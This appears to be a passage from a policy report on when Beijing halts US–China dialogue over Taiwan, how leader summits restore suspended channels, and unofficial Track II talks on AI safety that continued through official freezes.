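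China already uses the restriction that best fits a dispute over arms sales, a ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users. The truce left that ban in place, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America. Beijing can enforce it more strictly, but to add much pressure over Taiwan it would have to cut off civilian manufacturers as well, which would probably end the truce and bring back American tariffs and technology restrictions.

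Beijing might then prefer to cancel talks because that would do China less harm. In 2022 it stopped work on climate, drugs and crime but left economic and trade talks alone. In a new dispute over Taiwan, protecting the trade truce could give it a reason to retaliate in other channels, the opposite of what the substitution argument predicts. A longer or more dangerous crisis would weaken that reason, since Chinese leaders would care less about preserving the truce.

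Buyers are looking for other suppliers but will not find enough soon. The Australian company Lynas does not expect to produce yttrium at its Malaysian plant until 2028, and USA Rare Earth has sent samples from a demonstration plant in Colorado to one customer. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up with China's rare-earth output within ten months. Freedom Bunker called this overly optimistic and reported that China should keep its dominance until at least 2030, so Beijing will probably still have this leverage in any Taiwan crisis before then.

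## Why some Taiwan disputes stop dialogue and others do not

Beijing's broadest suspensions followed disputes over Taiwan, but Washington has also sold arms to Taiwan and sent senior officials there without Beijing suspending any talks. The table lists ten Taiwan-related acts since 1995. Beijing halted a channel of dialogue after five of them and declared no general halt after the other five, which included a record arms sale.

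| Date | Act | Size or rank | China's response | Did Beijing halt talks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | US visa for Lee Teng-hui | Taiwan's president | Cancelled visits, missile tests | Yes, on several subjects |
| October 2008 | Arms package | About $6.5 billion | Broke off military exchanges for about five months | Yes, military |
| January 2010 | Arms package | About $6.4 billion | Broke off military exchanges for nearly a year | Yes, military |
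| September 2011 | Upgrade of Taiwan's older F-16 fighters | About $5.9 billion | Protests, a few military exchanges put off | Hardly |
| August 2019 | Sale of 66 new F-16s | About $8 billion | Threat to sanction the firms involved | No |
| August and September 2020 | Visits to Taipei by Health Secretary Alex Azar and Under Secretary of State Keith Krach | Cabinet member; senior diplomat | Military flights across the middle of the strait | No |
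| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taipei | Speaker of the House | Missile launches, exercises, eight countermeasures | Yes, on eight subjects |
| April 2023 | Meeting in California between Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, and Speaker Kevin McCarthy | President and Speaker | Three days of exercises, sanctions on two American institutions that hosted Tsai | No |
| December 2023 to June 2024 | Four arms sales | About $1 billion in total | Sanctions on six firms; nuclear talks put on hold in July 2024 | Yes, nuclear |
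| December 2025 | Eight arms packages | $11.1 billion | Sanctions on 20 firms and 10 executives, exercises | None declared |

Neither the size of an arms sale nor the type of act predicts whether Beijing halts dialogue. Beijing put nuclear talks on hold after about $1 billion of sales but declared no halt after a package eleven times as large. Three of the six arms deals led to a halt, as did two of the four visits and meetings.

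The list omits many smaller sales, most of which did not stop dialogue. After one in late 2024, for example, Beijing sanctioned 13 American military firms and six executives, according to TRT World's *China sanctions US military companies over Taiwan arms sales*.

### December 2025

The eight arms packages of December 2025 included 60 howitzers with related equipment for more than $4 billion, 82 HIMARS rocket launchers, 420 ATACMS missiles and more than $1 billion of loitering drones, according to TRT World's *China sanctions US defence firms, executives over record Taiwan arms sales*. China's foreign ministry called Taiwan "the first red line" in the relationship. On 26 December it froze any Chinese assets of the sanctioned US defence firms and executives and barred people in China from dealing with them.

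The sanctions probably did little harm. Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* describes them as largely symbolic, because American arms makers do little business in China and their executives are unlikely to have assets there. The military response was more visible. LatestLY's *China Ends Exercise Justice Mission 2025 Around Taiwan* (2025) reports that by 31 December the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had completed "Justice Mission 2025", an exercise by its army, navy, air force and rocket force in the strait and on several sides of the island.

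Neither step closed a channel to Washington, but Beijing also took an unannounced step. After the sale, it cancelled a round of negotiations over a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, according to a *Financial Times* report that cited unnamed people and was relayed by Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*. Randy Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, later gave a similar account on the record, saying Chinese officials had told him in July 2026 that "a previous decision on Taiwan arms sales" had delayed the visit. *China yet to invite Pentagon policy chief to Beijing* (Gökmen, 2026) relayed his account from Politico.

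The December 2025 sale is therefore only a partial example of a sale that left dialogue intact. Beijing declared no suspension and went ahead with a summit that both presidents wanted, receiving Colby's superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in May 2026 as part of Trump's delegation. But it withheld a visit by Colby that the Pentagon wanted. He had no invitation by August and had apparently still not gone by early December.

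### Which explanations fit

**Rank and visibility** could explain the two broadest halts, which involved Taiwan's president in 1995 and the Speaker of the House in 2022. But Beijing closed no channels when a Taiwanese president and a Speaker met in April 2023, or when Azar became the highest-ranking cabinet member to visit Taiwan since Washington ended formal relations in 1979. Rank also cannot explain the halts of 2008, 2010 and 2024, when nobody travelled and Beijing was objecting to notices to Congress.

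**Precedent** explains the pattern somewhat better. In 1995, Lee became the first sitting Taiwanese president to visit the United States. In 2022, Pelosi became the first Speaker in 25 years to visit Taipei, so Beijing was trying to keep a rare event from becoming a custom. Precedent also fits 2011, when President Obama upgraded fighters that Taiwan already owned but did not sell it the new ones it had asked for. It fails in 2019, when Trump sold Taiwan new fighters for the first time since 1992 and Beijing only threatened sanctions on the manufacturers. Speaker McCarthy's 2023 meeting with Taiwan's president also set a precedent, because no Speaker had met a Taiwanese president on American soil since 1979. But it replaced a trip to Taipei that McCarthy had talked of making, and Chinese leaders may have compared it with the visit they had avoided.

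**An approaching summit** seems to protect the summit itself and the trade talks around it, while leaving Beijing free to halt less important channels. Beijing was more careful in December 2025, four months before Trump was due to visit. But in 2022 it suspended cooperation even though Biden and Xi were already discussing their first in-person meeting as presidents. In 2010, the freeze on military contact continued while China's president, Hu Jintao, attended a summit in Washington that April.

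Domestic politics helps explain Beijing's tougher responses in 1995, when hardliners pressed Jiang Zemin, and in 2022, when Xi was about to seek a third term. By April 2023 Xi had secured that term and had less need to look firm. But an approaching Communist Party congress does not reliably make Beijing tougher. Its response in 2011 was mild, even though a congress was due to choose a new leader the following year.

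How much Washington values a channel does more to explain which talks Beijing stops than when it stops them. The Pentagon has wanted military contact throughout, and Beijing cut it in 2008, 2010 and 2022. Colby's eagerness probably made his visit more useful to Beijing as leverage. "His number one goal right now is to speak at China's National Defense University," one person told Politico, as Gökmen reported. But Washington also valued military talks in 2019, and Beijing mostly let them continue.

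**Having little left to suspend** explains 2020 well, because the cabinet-level dialogues had lapsed by then and each government had just closed one of the other's consulates. This explanation only partly fits 2023. Beijing had not yet restored the military channels it closed over Pelosi's visit, but climate talks had reopened and the two sides still had to rearrange Blinken's postponed trip. Beijing disrupted neither, and Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan in Vienna five weeks after Tsai met McCarthy. The explanation does not fit December 2025 or that year's tariffs, because most of the channels suspended in 2022 were running again.

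**Other tools** have become more plentiful. China has created three sanctions lists since 2020. According to Mondaq, it added the following numbers of parties under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, not all of them over Taiwan:

| Year | Parties added |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025 | 39 |

Beijing does not seem to have consistently used sanctions in place of suspending talks. In 2022 it made its broadest suspension and added only two parties to its sanctions lists, as expected if one replaced the other. But in 2024 it added 113 and also put the nuclear talks on hold, while in 2023 it sanctioned few and halted nothing over Tsai's meeting. In 2019 it had no such lists and still did not halt talks. Symbolic sanctions can show the Chinese public that Beijing has responded, and military exercises do so more vividly. Neither takes away anything American officials want,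 which may be why Beijing also held back Colby's visit. Rare-earth controls would hurt Washington more, but Beijing has so far used them mainly in disputes over trade and technology.

None of the seven explanations fits all ten cases. The clearest change is that since 2010 no arms sale has led Beijing to declare a halt to all military exchanges, although sales have grown. Beijing now responds publicly with sanctions and military exercises, and puts pressure on the Pentagon by withholding invitations, which outsiders may never notice.

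China's leaders were also publicly embarrassed before both broad halts, in 1995 and 2022. Lee got a visa that Chinese diplomats had ruled out, and Pelosi went to Taipei despite Beijing's warnings. In 2011 and 2023, by contrast, Washington or Taipei chose the less provocative of two options beforehand. Embarrassment may therefore matter more than rank, but these cases cannot test that idea because it was drawn from them.

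### How much ten cases can show

Comparing the ten cases cannot isolate one cause, because there are seven explanations and several of them predict the same outcome in the same year. Beijing may have shown restraint in December 2025 because a summit was approaching, because it had sanctions and mineral controls available, or because the dispute was over an arms sale rather than a visit.

The result also depends on what counts as a halt. The table includes the nuclear talks of 2024, although China had been refusing another round before it blamed Taiwan. It excludes 2011, when Beijing put off a few exchanges, and December 2025, when it cancelled talks about Colby's visit. A stricter definition would remove the 2024 case, and a looser one would add the other two. Making both changes would give six halts instead of five, with four over arms sales instead of three. Arms sales would then look more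 dangerous to dialogue, and the finding that Beijing has grown more tolerant of them since 2010 would look weaker.

Governments also give their reasons afterwards, when doing so is useful to them, as Beijing did over the nuclear talks. Gokce reported that when reporters asked about Colby's visit in May 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China's opposition to arms sales was "consistent and clear". He neither confirmed nor denied the condition. Schriver heard the explanation privately from officials who had an interest in making Washington regret the last sale before it approved the next one.

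The hardest problem is that the table, like any record of suspensions, leaves out threats that worked. McCarthy's decision not to go to Taipei in 2023 may be one example, and the arms package that Washington has been holding since early 2026 is a much clearer one.

### The sale that has not happened

The arms package is worth about $14 billion, which would surpass the record set in December 2025, and includes Patriot interceptors and NASAMS, another air defence missile system. Some news reports say that Congress approved it in January 2026, while Mint reports that the administration planned to notify Congress in February and delayed after Beijing objected. Both can be right if congressional leaders cleared the sale informally, as they usually do before the formal notice. Beijing normally protests against the formal notice, which Washington has not issued.

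Beijing's pressure has centred on meetings between the presidents. On 4 February Xi raised arms sales to Taiwan in a telephone call with Trump and urged prudence. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had threatened to cancel Trump's visit, then planned for April, over the arms package. Two American officials thought Beijing was bluffing, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. The war with Iran delayed the visit until May, when Washington had still not approved the sale.

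In a Fox News interview taped in Beijing, Trump then said he was holding the Taiwan arms package "in abeyance" and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. No recent president had described such a package in those terms. He was referring to the weapons, though the remark has often been shortened to a claim that Taiwan itself is the chip. He said he had discussed the sale with Xi "in great detail". The "Six Assurances" that the Reagan administration gave Taiwan in 1982 include a commitment not to consult Beijing on such sales. Trump brushed this aside, asking whether he was supposed to refuse to talk "because I have an agreement wrote in 1982", as Mint's *Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing* reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that policy had not changed, and a bipartisan group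 of senators had already written to Trump that support for Taiwan was "not up for negotiation".

Before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, the Japanese news agency Kyodo, citing unnamed sources, reported that Beijing had renewed its threat and would cancel the summit if Washington approved new arms sales first. According to The Straits Times' version of the report, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, Trump badly wanted the meeting because he hoped to show diplomatic achievements before November's midterm elections. Washington did not approve the sales, and the summit went ahead.

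In 2022 a dispute over Taiwan led to the suspension of US–China cooperation. In 2026, by contrast, the United States seems to be shaping its Taiwan policy to protect its relationship with China. If the White House values the summit more than announcing an arms sale promptly, Beijing never has to show whether it would have carried out its threats.

Trump is linking issues too. He has called the arms sale a bargaining chip, so he expects something in return, perhaps on trade or technology. Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi pointed out in *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) that Beijing can use the same bargaining to delay the package further. So far Beijing appears to have gained more, since Washington has put off the sale for most of a year and no Chinese concession has been publicly tied to the delay.

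A rival explanation, that American factories cannot make enough missiles, fits the hold on the package less well. *Arms, chips and communiqués* says that Washington paused the package to make sure it had enough for the war with Iran. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, report that Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion of equipment it has already ordered. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence scholar in Taiwan, told them he did not think the delays were political. Shortages clearly slow deliveries, but they are a weaker reason to withhold a notice to Congress, which does not commit factories to a delivery date. The war also began only in late February, after Xi had objected and Washington had planned to send the notice. Trump himself described the package as something to negotiate with.

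So far, the effect on Taiwan is limited to new arms sales. The $11 billion package is going ahead, and by mid-November Taiwan had received five of the 66 F-16s that Trump approved in 2019. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said in September that Washington had told him of no change to existing sales, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

Beijing may want only a delay in arms sales. Dennis Wilder, a former China specialist at the CIA, told the *Financial Times* that Chinese officials knew Trump would not end the sales and mainly wanted to spare Xi embarrassment around his visit to Washington. That aim is less modest in 2026 than it would be if the two presidents met once a year, because they have had a meeting to protect every few months. After the September summit, analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid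 more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) expected Washington to hold off because two more meetings were coming. The midterm elections then passed without an approval. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump to keep "doing the right thing" to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The word "keep" suggests that he was satisfied with Washington's handling of Taiwan so far.

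Meanwhile military contact has grown. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo in Canada around the start of September. Defence officials held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreement within the American administration has slowed the talks, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), so Beijing is not always the reluctant side.

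Chinese commentary now defends such military contact in terms close to those American officials used in 2022. Hai Feng (2026) argued in *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, published in the state-run Global Times, that the two sides need to talk because they disagree so sharply over Taiwan, and wrote that "communication is not compromise, much less a concession." If Chinese leaders have adopted that view, Beijing has abandoned much of its reasoning for cancelling military talks after Pelosi's visit.

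The 2026 contacts cannot confirm such a change, because Washington has been holding back the arms package Beijing objects to most. Colby's visit is the better evidence from this period, and in that case Beijing did make contact depend on arms sales. According to Fakti.bg, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected no decision on the package until at least late December, perhaps after the two presidents meet in Miami. Other reports say Trump would like to put it off until 2028 or 2029. If he approves the package sooner, the visits the Pentagon is planning for Colby and Hegseth would be the easiest contacts for Beijing to cancel.

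## How leader summits restore suspended channels

Six of the eight kinds of cooperation that Beijing halted in August 2022 had restarted by the end of 2024. Biden and Xi agreed to five of those restarts in person, one in Bali and four at Woodside. The sixth, the return of migrants, resumed without an announcement by the two presidents. American officials had spent much of the time between the suspension and Woodside asking to resume the military talks, without success.

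### How a summit reopens a channel

1. **Officials prepare the terms.** Neither president wants to travel to a refusal, so their staff settle most of the results in advance. Wang Yi went to Washington in late October 2023, less than three weeks before Woodside. In September 2026 the two countries' trade teams finished a round of talks in New York just before Xi's state visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).
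2. **Each government publishes a list of results.** Beijing's list after the September visit had eight items, from a $30 billion tariff arrangement to two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. On a list that long, no single item looks like a concession.
3. **The leaders tell their governments to act.** On trade, Trump and Xi endorsed what their negotiators had agreed and gave "instructions that they be implemented", in the wording of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).
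4. **Officials hold a first session.** Until they do, the channel exists only on paper, and a new quarrel can still stop it.

The two governments usually publish separate lists of summit outcomes, which lets each president describe the same meeting differently at home. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) judges that Washington promoted deals after the May 2026 Beijing summit, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The White House defined the new relationship by "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had put "respect", a term Beijing often uses when discussing Taiwan, in front of those words.

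When each government publishes its own list of summit commitments, officials have to work out which version applies. After the Busan summit of 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on rare earths. But Beijing kept its April 2025 licensing requirements in force, and the two governments were still arguing over rare-earth supplies a year later.

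### Why officials seldom manage it alone

In China, permission to resume contact comes from the top leadership. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and the defence minister does not command its forces. A theatre commander cannot decide alone to take an American admiral's call. Admiral Aquilino's request went unanswered for a year and a half, possibly because his Chinese counterparts had no authority to reply.

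A Chinese official who proposes reopening a channel also has to argue that closing it has served its purpose, which is risky if the leadership has not reached that view. Once Xi has agreed to a restart, the official can carry out his decision without having to argue for it. Chinese military statements therefore cite the leaders' agreement. When the two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in November 2026, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) gave their aim as implementing the "important consensus" of the two heads of state. The US Indo-Pacific Command's statement, as relayed by UA.News, described discussions between operators about reducing unsafe incidents.

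American officials need less permission than their Chinese counterparts to resume talks, but more political cover. The Pentagon wanted military talks throughout 2022 and 2023, while the White House had to worry about critics who would call any meeting a reward for Beijing. A summit helps because both sides can resume talks without admitting fault. At Woodside, they announced that the talks would resume, but Washington did not apologise for Pelosi's visit and Beijing did not concede that its countermeasures had been a mistake.

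Officials have sometimes restarted contact without a summit, but usually as direct representatives of their leaders or after the leaders themselves had talked. Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, who each spoke directly for his president, ended the pause that followed the balloon incident when they met in Vienna in May 2023. The security dialogue that the two governments postponed in 2018 met eight days after Trump and Xi spoke by telephone. Deportation flights restarted in March 2024 following a meeting between two ministers, four months after the Woodside summit.

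A summit does not reopen every suspended channel. The 2010 freeze on military contact continued after Hu Jintao visited Washington that April. It ended the following January, when Robert Gates went to Beijing about a week before Hu's state visit to Washington. Beijing reopened the channel to prepare for that summit.

### Bali, where the first session came too late

Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, just over three months after Beijing's countermeasures. They agreed to resume climate talks and to send Blinken to Beijing. The climate envoys could start at once because both were at the UN climate conference in Egypt, then in its second week.

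Blinken's trip needed more preparation, and he was not due to leave until 3 February, 81 days after the summit. The balloon crossed the United States that week, and he did not reach Beijing until seven months after the presidents had agreed to the trip. If he had gone in December, he would have finished his visit before most Americans had heard of the balloon. The row would still have happened, but officials would already have met and could have scheduled further meetings.

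The Bali summit also did not reopen the military channels. Later that November, Austin and Wei Fenghe agreed that operational commanders should talk, but no such talks followed. Biden and Xi agreed to the same thing at Woodside a year later, and the commanders spoke in September 2024. This suggests that a minister's agreement carried less weight than Xi's, though the balloon incident had also damaged military relations soon after the ministers met.

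### Woodside and the wait on either side of it

Blinken's trip to Beijing and Li Shangfu's dismissal had removed some obstacles by the time Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023. At the meeting, the presidents restored three military channels and counternarcotics cooperation.

The table separates the wait for a summit from the wait for a first meeting after it. For comparison, it includes two channels that Beijing had not suspended.

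| Channel | Summit that agreed to it | Suspension to summit | Summit to first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ambassador in Washington, recalled in June 1995 | New York, October 1995 | 4 months | He returned around the time of the summit |
| Climate talks | Bali, November 2022 | 3 months | Days |
| Blinken's visit | Bali | Not suspended | 31 weeks, after the balloon delayed it |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Woodside, November 2023 | 15 months | 8 weeks |
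| Drug cooperation | Woodside | 15 months | 11 weeks, when a new working group met in Beijing |
| Maritime safety meetings (MMCA) | Woodside | 15 months | 20 weeks |
| Theatre commanders' call | Woodside | 15 months | 43 weeks |
| Board of Trade | Beijing, May 2026 | New | 26 weeks |

The channels that Woodside restored were delayed far longer before the summit, while officials waited for the presidents, than after it. The time needed after a summit depended on how much was already in place. The policy talks resumed first because officials use them to plan the other military exchanges. The commanders' call, which had little or no precedent, came last. The Board of Trade, a new body with no old agenda to reuse, needed half a year and a second summit.

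The summit's own effect is harder to determine. A Chinese leadership that had decided to improve relations would both agree to a summit and reopen channels, even if neither caused the other. Chinese pilots seem to have become more careful before the safety talks resumed, which fits that explanation. But Beijing was already willing to improve relations in June 2023, when Xi received Blinken, and it still refused to restore military contact. It agreed five months later. One plausible reason is that Beijing was saving the military channels as a concession to offer at Woodside, in which case the prospect of a summit delayed their reopening.

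### Busan and the three meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi temporarily restored trade flows when they met in Busan on 30 October 2025. They had no suspended dialogue to restore because Beijing had limited its retaliation to trade. As usual, negotiators had settled the terms beforehand, in Kuala Lumpur four days earlier. Washington's concessions ran only until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, so officials would have to meet again.

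After the Beijing meeting of May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the new trade and investment boards the cornerstone of the agreement and listed purchases including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm goods. It named no military or drug channel, since the main ones were already running. China's commerce ministry had published its own version a day earlier. Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) described the result as a deal about "the need to keep dealing".

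The September visit to Washington produced more for the military channels. Xi called for regular dialogue between the two militaries, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). The militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" and to continue their joint search in China for the remains of missing American servicemen. Beijing reported that joint anti-drug work had recently broken several cases and led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. The AI Dialogue also dates from this visit. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the promise to keep meeting as perhaps the biggest result for both sides.

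The two presidents' instruction allowed officials to meet but did not settle the military memorandum. The working group on crisis communication met 39 days after the summit, but the two sides had still not announced a signed text when Trump and Xi met again, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added the least. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship they had named in May, but published no details or timetable. América TeVé's *Xi proyecta la influencia global de China* reported no announcements on the Board of Trade or the planned tariff cuts.

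Officials did meet several times around the presidents' meeting, though. The Board of Trade held its first session six days before it, and the board's farm working group met four days after. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the maritime agreement. Their talks began a day before the presidents met, so the "consensus" the officers were implementing must have come from earlier summits. Officers had also held the year's first working group in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, two weeks after the Beijing summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The forum has met twice a year since 2024, so neither session restored a suspended channel, and both would probably have taken place without a summit. The Board of Trade's timing is better evidence that an approaching summit makes officials finish their work.

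None of the three meetings led Beijing to allow Elbridge Colby's visit, which it had tied to arms sales. Summits have so far reopened channels only where Beijing was willing to drop its condition.

A fourth meeting had not taken place by 2 December 2026. The G20 summit is due on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami. After a call between Marco Rubio and Wang Yi, the State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend. Beijing had still not confirmed the trip later that month, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. On 2 December the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa still listed him as an expected guest.

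### The price of relying on summits

The most obvious drawback of relying on summits is delay. The Bali and Woodside summits were a year apart, so leaders had to wait a year for their next chance to reopen any channel still closed after Bali. In 2026 Trump and Xi met 19 weeks after their May summit and again eight weeks after that. More frequent meetings shorten the wait, but they also give Washington more reasons to hold back arms sales to Taiwan.

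A suspension also lets Beijing demand concessions for reopening a channel. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a year of drug talks was worth 4 points to Washington and 2 to Beijing. Before a suspension, both get those benefits without making concessions. After one, Washington would gain from conceding anything up to 4 points for another year of talks. Beijing loses 2.5 points in a 15-month halt, so it comes out ahead if it can get concessions worth more than that for the restart. Washington can refuse, since Beijing also wants its 2 points a year back, but a president who wants results to announce is in a weak position to wait.

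Washington probably restored drug cooperation at the Woodside summit by agreeing to lift a penalty unrelated to Pelosi's visit. Within days of the summit, the US Commerce Department removed a forensic institute of China's police ministry from its trade blacklist, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing had complained for years that the listing obstructed work on drugs. No comparable US concession is publicly known for the military channels, and removing the institute from the blacklist may have been a small concession in return for help against fentanyl.

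Washington did the same with the fentanyl tariff, which it halved at Busan in return for Chinese commitments. Governments have a reason to suspend cooperation or impose tariffs if they can later get concessions for reversing those steps.

Agreements made at summits also depend on the two leaders who made them. Edgard Kagan, a former White House official for East Asia, said in September that Trump was presenting the summit "very much as about his personal relationship with Xi", while Xi was being more cautious. An election or a falling-out can end arrangements that depend on rapport. The nuclear and AI talks that Biden and Xi backed at Woodside did not outlast Biden's presidency. The maritime safety meetings restarted at the same summit have continued because they are based on an old agreement and officers plan the next round at the end of each one. Once restarted, a channel like that can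 continue without another summit.

### "Irreplaceable"

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that leaders' diplomacy plays an irreplaceable leading role, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits the statement. The argument for this view is that only the presidents can set a direction that every ministry has to follow, especially when other parts of the two governments are still adding sanctions and export controls. Military contact in 2022 and 2023 supports his view, since ministers, admirals and a secretary of state all failed to restore it.

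In the same remarks, he said that the two teams must keep communicating and that the key was to act on what the leaders had agreed. Wu Xinbo, a scholar of international relations at Fudan University, similarly told Global Times (2026) that the presidents had reached their understandings in Beijing and Washington and that working teams now had to put them into practice.

Critics say the meetings have become a substitute for results. In the news agency report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts argued that Trump had gained little from three summits. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, told the agency that Xi's goal had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", and that the summits had achieved it. China was on track to meet its soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments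 remained far below their level before the trade war escalated, and Beijing had not freed two detained Americans whose release Washington was demanding. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group said the United States had "gained nothing" strategically.

The critics' argument is strong on purchases and minerals, which can be counted. It is weaker on the channels themselves, because contact between officials is useful even when the talks produce no deal. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* valued the September summit mainly for working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. But Washington can get that benefit without a presidential meeting every few months if the groups set their own meeting schedules. The Board of Trade will show whether they can, since it has not yet operated without a summit approaching.

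## Unofficial AI safety dialogues during official freezes

On 29 September 2023, almost seven weeks before the Woodside summit restored talks between the Pentagon and China's military, Colin Kahl met Chinese experts in Milan. Kahl, who had recently been US under secretary of defense for policy, spoke to more than 30 people at a meeting on AI and international security. This account comes from CISS (2023), the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which co-hosted the meeting.

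Diplomats call unofficial dialogues Track II. Scholars, scientists, company staff and former officials attend, and none represents a government. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Track II talks on AI continued through both the freeze that followed Pelosi's visit and the tariff conflict of 2025, although the longest-running series met less often than usual during each.

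### The groups and their work

The Milan meeting was the eighth round of a dialogue that CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began in October 2019. The dialogue's first chairs were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general. The Chinese team later included academics in law, engineering and foreign policy, two retired senior colonels, and some members "who prefer not to be identified", according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024).

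Several participants described their methods in a Brookings panel transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said they did this because a military that thinks its rival does not understand the dangers expects that rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. The memos showed that both sides knew the risks. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed game scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell which country it belonged to. Americans and Chinese later played these games on the same team.

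The group's main product is a glossary. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, with 25 in common. In August 2024 the two sides published parallel definitions, so readers can compare how each defines phrases such as "meaningful human control". In February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms on AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

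The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists from China and the West, so they are broader than a US–China exchange. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started them in October 2023, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the early meetings. Participants issue joint statements. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI developers. Six months later in Venice, they worked on how to enforce those red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

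Other groups discuss AI as one of several subjects. CISS has a separate dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, holds talks on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, and these end in written recommendations to both governments. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, hosts a forum at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues.

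### Meetings during the freezes

| Date | Unofficial meeting | Official relations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2022 | Brookings–CISS, sixth round, online | Four months before Pelosi's visit |
| 10 August and 19 September 2023 | Brookings–CISS glossary group, online | Military and drug talks suspended |
| 29 September 2023 | Brookings–CISS, eighth round, Milan | Military and drug talks suspended |
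| 18–20 October 2023 | IDAIS, first meeting, Ditchley Park, England | Four weeks before Woodside |
| 13–14 February 2025 | Brookings–CISS, twelfth round, Munich | Nine days after the first fentanyl tariff |
| 3 April 2025 | Carnegie–CISS, online | The day after Trump announced worldwide tariffs |
| 15–16 November 2025 | Brookings–CISS, thirteenth round, Dubai | Two weeks after the Busan truce |

The Brookings–CISS group met less often in both periods. From October 2020 to April 2022 it met every six months, according to the dates in CISS (2022). At that pace it would have held two more rounds before Milan, but it held only one, before August 2023. From February 2024 to February 2025 the rounds were about four months apart, and then nine months passed before Dubai. The group seems to have missed about one round in each period. By comparison, the official maritime safety meetings and defence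 policy talks probably missed two annual rounds each after Pelosi's visit.

Covid-19, rather than the freeze, may have caused the first of these delays, because China kept strict pandemic controls until December 2022. The pandemic is also why the group had been meeting online since 2020. CISS gave no reason for the longer gap in 2025.

The Carnegie meeting of April 2025 is weaker evidence of resilience than its date suggests, because its organisers must have arranged it before Trump's announcement and tariffs had not yet peaked. The participants discussed how Washington assessed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and agreed that the two countries should coordinate more on safety standards. According to CISS (2025), the two chairs closed by naming industry dialogues and meetings in third countries among the routes still open for cooperation.

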